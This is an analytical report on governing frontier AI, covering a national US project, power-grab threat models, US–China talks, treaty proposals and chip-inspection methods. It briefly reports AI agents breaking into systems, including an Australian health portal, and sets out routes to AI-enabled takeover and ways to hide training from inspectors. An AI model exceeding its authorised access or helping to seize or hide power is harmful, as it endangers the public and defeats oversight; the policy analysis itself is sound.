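The best argument for a single project is that it would end the race inside the United States and leave more time for safety tests. A government can also guard model weights with security that few companies could match, and voters can remove its leaders.

However, a single project would remove the rivals that now check one another. Outsiders would probably learn less, because secrecy laws would cover the work. If the project got its safety methods wrong, no other American laboratory would be trying different ones.

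Several companies or governments could instead run a laboratory together, much as European states run the physics laboratory CERN. If no partner could start a training run or copy the weights without the others, each would check the rest. This rule would also slow the laboratory, and partners who feared falling behind might keep private projects going. The arrangement would work only if the partners could also detect training elsewhere.

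### Fewer than 25 people

These proposals all move power from companies to governments. In a November 2026 analysis, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimated about a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment. Most of that risk involves a head of government, which bears directly on whether moving power to governments is wise.

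Under the second assumption, the AI does what its controllers want, so the danger comes from the controllers. Forethought's Rose Hadshar and the careers charity 80,000 Hours have described several ways a power grab could happen. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* describes autocratisation, in which a leader already in office uses AI to watch opponents and enforce the law against them until nobody can mount a challenge. Another way is a military takeover by someone who has secretly made the armed forces' AI loyal to them. A company could also build its own weapons, as in Cotra's scenario.

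Hadshar's other route, which she describes in an interview with 80,000 Hours, does not require a coup. She describes a rich society in which elections continue and the candidate with the most attractive handouts wins. Behind the scenes, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe. Voters go along with it because they are getting richer.

In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball explains why a head of government might now succeed in ruling without consent, where earlier ones failed. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police to obey them, officials to carry out policy, and workers to pay taxes, and any of these groups could refuse. If machines can fight, administer and produce the revenue, a ruler no longer needs their cooperation. Ball works for OpenAI, which would lose power to a stronger state, though he was giving his own opinion.

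The 23 per cent figure is a judgement, because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate. Small changes in judgement can change such a figure a lot. For example, if a takeover needed five steps, and each had a 75 per cent chance once the previous one had happened, the overall chance would be about 24 per cent. At 65 per cent a step it would be 12 per cent, and at 85 per cent it would be 44 per cent. The estimate also assumes that superintelligence arrives and stays under human control. If there were an even chance of both happening, the overall risk from this source would be about 11 or 12 per cent.

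The claim about who would take over is better supported than the number. Heads of government already command armies, police and intelligence services, and many have entrenched themselves with much weaker tools. A chief executive would first have to acquire these institutions or win over the people who control them.

This objection is strongest against a national project, which would give one president both the most capable system and the power to use it. A power to stop training is less dangerous because it does not by itself give the holder a system to misuse. But it can still lead to access, as happened when Anthropic promised the government early access to later models in the settlement that ended the export order. A law that creates a veto over training could forbid officials from trading it for access and leave the decision about military use to a different body.

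Company charters can also help a developer refuse government demands, a purpose their designers rarely stress. A board with the power to dismiss a chief executive can also support one who refuses a president's demand. A nationalised developer would have no separate board to refuse a demand like the one the Pentagon made of Anthropic.

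## International agreements: the US–China dialogue and the treaty proposals

A national law against a training run binds only the developers under that country's jurisdiction, so restraining both OpenAI and DeepSeek takes an agreement between the American and Chinese governments. By early December 2026 the two countries had agreed to talk about AI and to tell each other about accidents. Researchers have drafted far stronger agreements, with inspectors, chip registers and limits on training, but no government has adopted one.

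### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that China and the United States would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*). China's commerce ministry announced that the first session took place in September as part of wider trade talks (第一财经, *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the session. Days later, President Xi Jinping visited President Trump in Washington, and both governments published short texts on what the leaders had agreed.

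*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the US and Chinese texts together, and they are nearly identical. Each sets up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", promises another round in or by November, and creates a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. But the American text calls the subject "Super Intelligence", while the Chinese text calls it AI. The US claims in its fact sheet, which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) largely reprints, that both leaders agreed to use Trump's term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Beijing's foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording".

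For now, both governments evidently use "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, but the choice of word could matter one day. AI researchers use the term for systems far more capable than people, so a channel for superintelligence incidents, read literally, might not cover any existing system.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this. China's state news agency reported a vaguer and broader remark by Xi, who told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Xi and President Biden had reached a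 narrower and firmer understanding in Lima in 2024, when they affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. By early December neither government appeared to have published a result.

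A previous US–China dialogue did not last. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's team included political and foreign policy officials. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the channel disappeared when the US administration changed. The new dialogue also relies on two people, Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge," but Trump has two years left in office.

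### A hotline for accidents

Suppose an American developer's AI agents break into a Chinese hospital's network during a test and shut the network down. For the channel to help, the developer has to notice and tell the US government. Officials then have to judge the incident serious enough to report, call someone in Beijing who has authority to respond, and convince that person it was an accident.

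The channel could fail at the first step, when companies report incidents to their own governments. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems that make AI companies report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal requirement, and reports under SB 53 go to California's emergency office. OpenAI's engineers also took about two months to understand what their own agents had been doing in 2026, so a quick phone line would not have sped up the warning.

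The governments also haven't said publicly what counts as an incident. Triolo would expect an alert whenever an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the two sides would concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as the hospital. Triolo's version would cover a break-in that damaged nothing, but Chan's probably would not.

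Convincing the other side is harder still. In The Straits Times article *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, researcher Christopher LaRoche notes that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. A government that had launched one would also deny it. Technical logs would be better evidence than an official's word, but they might expose a company's secrets or an intelligence agency's methods. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well each side protects such information.

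The hotline could still prevent a war that neither country wanted, which is reason enough to build it. But it would be used only after something had gone wrong, and it gives neither government a say over what the other's companies train. It also leaves out every other country. A line between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia, which says an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health data portals.

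### Britain's compact, the UN panel and the European convention

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a global agreement that people must always keep control over AI. He proposed four "guardrails" in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should also serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

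Burnham had just received a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though it "remain[s] highly uncertain" about this. Burnham wants the G20, a group of the largest economies that includes the United States and China, to agree a "Manchester Compact" when Britain hosts its summit on 27–28 November 2027. He acknowledged that the world couldn't wait until then to act.

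The third guardrail comes closest to training. In the transcript *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister suggested that the independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs". They could then see a training run in progress, but he did not say that anyone could stop it. Liam Byrne, the MP questioning him, observed that Anthropic had recently redacted a lot of the evidence an evaluator had published about the company. Embedded experts are of limited use to a foreign government if the lab decides what they can disclose.

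G20 declarations are not legally binding, so the compact would be a political promise. The G20 also works by consensus, so Trump, who has dismissed the need for international guardrails, could water it down. His government's testing centre gets about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Burnham's most useful contribution may be the draft international standards that the British institute is to publish, because any country could write them into its own law without waiting for a summit.

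The United Nations has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence on AI's risks and benefits, much as climate scientists do for governments. Its mandate excludes military uses, and it can't give orders to states or companies. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that UN bodies lack the speed and technical capacity to keep pace with AI, and that consensus decisions tend to settle on what the least willing member will accept. A shared account of the facts would still help, since two governments that disagree about what a model can do are unlikely to agree on a limit.

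The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, produced the only actual treaty in this group. Its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join. States that ratify it must ensure that uses of AI respect those values. The convention lets parties exempt national security activities, does not apply to national defence, and mostly leaves out research and development. A frontier training run is research and development for most purposes, so the convention has the same gap as the EU's AI Act.

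| Arrangement | Does it bind anyone? | Does it reach training? |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Political commitments only | No |
| Shenzhen understanding on military decisions | No written text | No |
| Manchester Compact | Nothing agreed yet | Perhaps, if evaluators work inside laboratories |
| UN scientific panel | No | It can study training but not limit it |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | Mostly exempt |

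### Nuclear institutions rebuilt around chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes four institutions that might help governments move from arrangements like these to enforceable ones. He draws on nuclear governance, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites and most countries have promised, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), not to acquire nuclear weapons.

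**National regulation.** A developer would tell its government before a frontier training run, and later would have to show that the run was acceptably safe. In time a regulator could refuse permission, as regulators already can for rocket launches and some biological experiments. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. No company had reached the third level, which would probably stop a criminal gang. Auditors would check the largest data centres for secret runs, and regulators could eventually decide whether a company may release a risky model. The threshold would start at 10²⁶ FLOP and rise over time so that the rules always covered only a few systems.

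An **International AI Agency** would check that each country's regulation met a common standard. It would grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes, which began among American allies. It would test frontier models before it tried inspecting data centres. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, as the IAEA does with nuclear medicine and power.

Under a **Secure Chips Agreement**, every advanced chip would have a unique identity and an entry in a registry. Officials would record each change of owner and audit chips at random. Countries without a regulatory system certified by the agency could not import advanced chips. This agreement would make the others enforceable, because a government that ignored the agency would lose its chip supply, and a company that ignored its government would lose permission to build a large cluster.

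In a joint project, the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier AI systems together at highly secure sites. They would start with a pilot, increase funding if it worked, absorb the remaining projects, and finally make agreements with adversaries.

Belfield chose chips because so few companies make them. He counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. He expected 5 to 10 companies to matter. He acknowledges that his plan would be much less persuasive if algorithms improved greatly or developers learned to train across scattered sites, two of the trends that worry Barnett in *The Closing Window*.

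Belfield wrote that "the first steps have already been taken", but Trump has since revoked one of them, Biden's requirement that developers report large training runs. Belfield's chip agreement also assumes that every country needs imported chips, but China is building its own industry, and each year of American export controls gives it more reason to. The threat of a cutoff therefore works best on countries that were never likely to build a frontier model.

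### A treaty to stop

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft treaty that would halt frontier training until people know how to build superintelligence without catastrophe. Belfield wants governments to supervise such training rather than halt it.

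The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and supervise runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. On Belfield's figures, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took twenty times the upper limit, so every current frontier developer would have to stop training new models at anything like today's scale. People could keep using existing models.

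To back up the ceiling, the draft would require anyone with more chips than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s to keep them in a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a hidden cluster that small could not do much on its own. Members would also forbid research that makes training more efficient or helps developers avoid inspection. This research ban is the most intrusive part of the draft, because it would make some ordinary computer science illegal and inspectors would have to interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers to enforce it.

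| | Belfield's institutions | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Supervised development | A halt on the way to superintelligence |
| Members | American allies first, then others | A coalition led by the US and China |
| Thresholds | Scrutiny above 10²⁶ FLOP, rising over time | Supervision from 10²² FLOP, ban above 10²⁴ |
| Main duties | Notify, assess risk, protect models, test before release | Register chips, keep clusters in monitored sites, stop dangerous research |
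| Inspections | Data centre audits and random checks on chips | Monitoring of chips and their use, interviews, intelligence gathering |
| Response to a breach | Regulators halt the run; suppliers withhold chips | Sanctions first; sabotage or military force as a last resort |

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist. The proposal is still useful to a reader who doubts the danger, because it specifies what a serious halt would require, which slogans about a pause leave out. Both designs depend on one government being able to find out what another is doing with its chips.

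### How inspectors would check

**Declaring chips.** Each country would list its advanced chips with their serial numbers and locations. Inspectors would compare the lists with records from Nvidia, TSMC and the companies that build servers. If factories had shipped 5 million chips and countries declared 4.9 million, the missing 100,000 might be broken, lost, miscounted or part of a frontier cluster. Declarations would work fairly well for new chips, because so few firms make them, but badly for chips that have already been smuggled or that a Chinese factory made in secret.

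**Inspecting data centres.** Inspectors would visit the declared sites and count. They don't need to examine every chip. If an operator has secretly removed a share *f* of the chips and put dummies in their place, the chance of catching it with *n* random checks is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips in a hall (1 per cent) were dummies, checking 300 chips would find at least one dummy about 95 per cent of the time. The inspectors have to choose the chips themselves, and the serial numbers must be hard to forge. Inspectors could use seals and cameras to monitor the hall between visits. All of this is possible with existing equipment, but no inspector has a legal right to enter a foreign data centre and do it.

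Checking how a chip is used is difficult because a chip training a forbidden model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. Belfield describes a test in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with a secret training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects trade secrets but means the test can't distinguish training from ordinary service.

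A more informative method would have the developer save copies of a model at intervals during training, along with the data it used. An inspector picks one interval, repeats that part of the training on trusted machines and compares the results. Repeating 1 per cent of a run takes 1 per cent of its compute. If the results match, the record is probably accurate, but the inspector also has to check what the chips were doing the rest of the time. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator can explain only 90 per cent of them, the rest could supply about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is MIRI's ceiling. Researchers have worked on such methods for several years, but no country relies on them to check a rival.

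A cruder approach that may be ready sooner is for inspectors to restrict the cables between groups of chips. Chips that train a large model together exchange enormous amounts of data, so the separated groups could not easily train one model, though each could still serve customers. Progress in training models across distant sites would weaken this method too.

Intelligence agencies could now find most undeclared sites that hold 100,000 H100s. A cluster of that size needs about 140 megawatts, including servers and cooling. Satellites can spot the building, the substation and the cooling equipment, and power companies know where the electricity goes. A cluster of 1,000 chips needs about 1.4 megawatts and fits in an ordinary warehouse. To find sites that small, inspectors would depend on missing entries in the chip registry, informers and luck.

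| Step | Would it work today? |
|---|---|
| Declaring chips | For most new ones; older and smuggled chips would leave gaps |
| Inspecting declared data centres | Technically yes, but no treaty gives inspectors access |
| Checking what chips were used for | Only in part; the strongest methods remain research |
| Finding undeclared sites | Very large ones, yes; small ones, often not |

A treaty that banned only very large clusters could therefore start with existing tools. The MIRI draft, with its limit of 16 chips, would require much more than inspectors can now do outside declared sites.

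### What carries over from nuclear inspection

New START, which expired in February 2026, let the United States and Russia each conduct up to 18 inspections a year at the other's nuclear bases, despite their mutual distrust. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid the design. This precedent is useful because protecting secrets is also one of the main obstacles to an AI treaty. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights and training methods. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use without that access. They would need it to repeat part of a training run, unless engineers can build a machine that both governments trust to do the comparison and reveal only the result.

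Nuclear history also shows how inspections fail. The IAEA used to check mainly what governments declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites until its defeat in the 1991 war exposed it. Governments then drew up stronger rules, which let inspectors visit undeclared places in countries that accept the rules. The Biological Weapons Convention of the 1970s had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ weapons programme after joining.

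The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in several ways because AI models are software. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount stays steady because it depends on physics, but the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model falls whenever someone finds a better algorithm. A thief can copy model weights and leave the original in place, so the theft is harder to notice than the theft of a bomb. Inspectors can watch a country dismantle a missile, but a government that deletes a model can't prove that it kept no copy. Enriching uranium for a bomb usually takes a large, specialised plant, while a data centre could switch from shopping recommendations to a banned training run overnight.

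These differences favour controls on the manufacture and accumulation of chips, the input to AI most like nuclear material. They also support Barnett's case for acting before a dangerous model exists.

### Would a rival simply cheat?

Chatham House thinks that neither the United States nor China has much reason to sign an AI treaty. The United States can regulate its own companies without one, and both countries hope that winning the race will bring an advantage no rival could match. A government with that hope also has a motive to sign a treaty and then break it. Chan says an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

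An agreement can deter cheating without catching every violation, as long as it is likely to expose a forbidden project before the project pays off. Suppose inspectors and spies together have a 15 per cent chance of discovering a secret project in any given month. A project that needs a year would escape 14 per cent of the time, since 0.85¹² is about 0.14. If better algorithms cut the work to two months, it would escape 72 per cent of the time, and the same monthly chance of detection would be a much weaker deterrent.

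The calculation also assumes that discovery leads to a penalty. The IAEA can report a violator to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China could each veto any action against themselves there. In practice the penalty would be that the other country resumed training, which could deter a government that feared a race but would do little to deter one that was confident of winning. The MIRI draft also includes the possibility of sabotage or strikes on data centres. That threat is believable against a small country, but between two nuclear powers it would mean threatening to start the kind of war that the treaty is supposed to prevent.

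Governments could build trust in smaller steps. Washington and Beijing could each tell the other when a company starts a training run above a stated size, then exchange chip counts for a few civilian sites, then let inspectors count the chips at one of them. None of these steps requires either country to stop anything, and each would show whether the verification methods work. Chatham House expects a lasting system to come only after a crisis. That may well be right, but inspectors who had already practiced would be far more useful in a crisis than a draft treaty.

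### A treaty that keeps the leaders in front

Amodei puts Chinese models six to twelve months behind American ones. A halt would keep China behind, so Chinese negotiators would question why they should sign now. American negotiators would also question giving up the chance to extend their country's lead. The United States could offer chips in return for China's agreement, for example by allowing exports to Chinese data centres that admit inspectors. This would give China more computing power and let inspectors into the sites that matter most.

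On 16 November, two days before Trump landed in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department announced tighter curbs on China's access to chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the same week, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Brookings lists the link between chip controls and the dialogue as one of the questions officials still have to settle. Amodei wants both safety talks with China and tighter controls, but it is hard to see what China would gain from that combination other than a rival with safer AI.

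A halt would also protect today's companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could keep selling models trained with far more computation than the treaty allowed anyone else to use, and no newcomer could legally catch up. Governments would have to regulate those models somewhat like utilities and require their owners to serve rivals on fair terms. MIRI would presumably consider this a small drawback compared with the benefit of survival, but the decision about who may own the last generation of models would be worth trillions of dollars.

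The NPT has had this sort of inequality since 1970. It lets five countries keep nuclear weapons for the time being, and in exchange they promised to share civilian technology and negotiate towards disarmament. Most countries accepted the bargain, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and many governments complain that the five have not kept their promises.

### Countries with no frontier developer

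Most governments have no frontier AI developer to restrain. According to Chatham House, many developing countries care more about getting computing power, data and technology from the United States or China than about writing strict rules. Richer middle powers also worry about losing access, so they are reluctant to press for tough governance. To governments such as Kenya's or Indonesia's, a treaty to limit AI can look like an agreement between the United States and China to keep other countries from catching up.

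Both powers are courting these countries. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In November the United States signed an agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. Asked about the agreement, the Chinese foreign ministry called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to closed and exclusive circles, as 曾 (2026) reports in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*. The statement serves China's interests because American controls exclude China, but many other countries that want to buy chips could agree with it.

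Countries with few AI developers can still have considerable bargaining power. The Netherlands has the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and Malaysia and Brazil host data centres that Chinese firms want to rent. An inspection system that left such countries out would have gaps in the places most useful to smugglers. Belfield's proposed agency would offer them access and a share of the benefits. They would probably want more definite terms, such as a guaranteed amount of computing power in return for admitting inspectors, and seats on the body that judges violations. They could reasonably ask for those seats even if they never expected to train a large model, because an AI that escaped its developer's control would not stay in the country that built it.

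Britain has expertise and a respected testing institute, but it lacks the final say over a frontier developer because Google DeepMind, though based in London, has an American owner. This gives Burnham a reason to convene others and limits what he can promise on his own.

### One project, one set of keys

Belfield argues that a joint allied project would be more legitimate and secure, and less prone to misuse, than a project run by one technology giant or one state. The comparison is fair, since several governments would have to agree on what the system was for, and staff from one country could report abuses by another. But his plan ends with the joint project absorbing its remaining competitors. The allies would then have a single frontier developer and, as with a national project, no rivals to check it.

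The project would also be US-led. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department cut off foreign nationals from two American models with a single letter, and made no exception for allies. A partner government that had paid for a share of the joint project could also lose access unless it held something the US could not withdraw. It might keep a copy of the weights, which makes theft and misuse more likely, or hold one of several cryptographic keys that are all needed to run the system. If four governments each held a key, no president could use the system alone, but a response to an emergency would have to wait for all four.

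China would judge the project by what it might do, and an alliance that trained the world's strongest model and controlled the supply of chips could look like an attempt to win permanently. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase, when China would already have had years to build its own version. Opening talks with Beijing during the pilot would be safer, even if they covered only which uses both sides would rule out.

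The MIRI draft would keep any one group from controlling a superintelligent system, because nobody would build one, but it would concentrate power in the enforcers. The leading members would decide what counts as dangerous research, see where the world's chips are, and claim a right to attack a country that broke the rules. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons that UN inspectors had not found and that turned out not to exist. A treaty that allows military action would need at least a public technical finding by people the attacking governments did not appoint, and a vote that included countries without a frontier developer.
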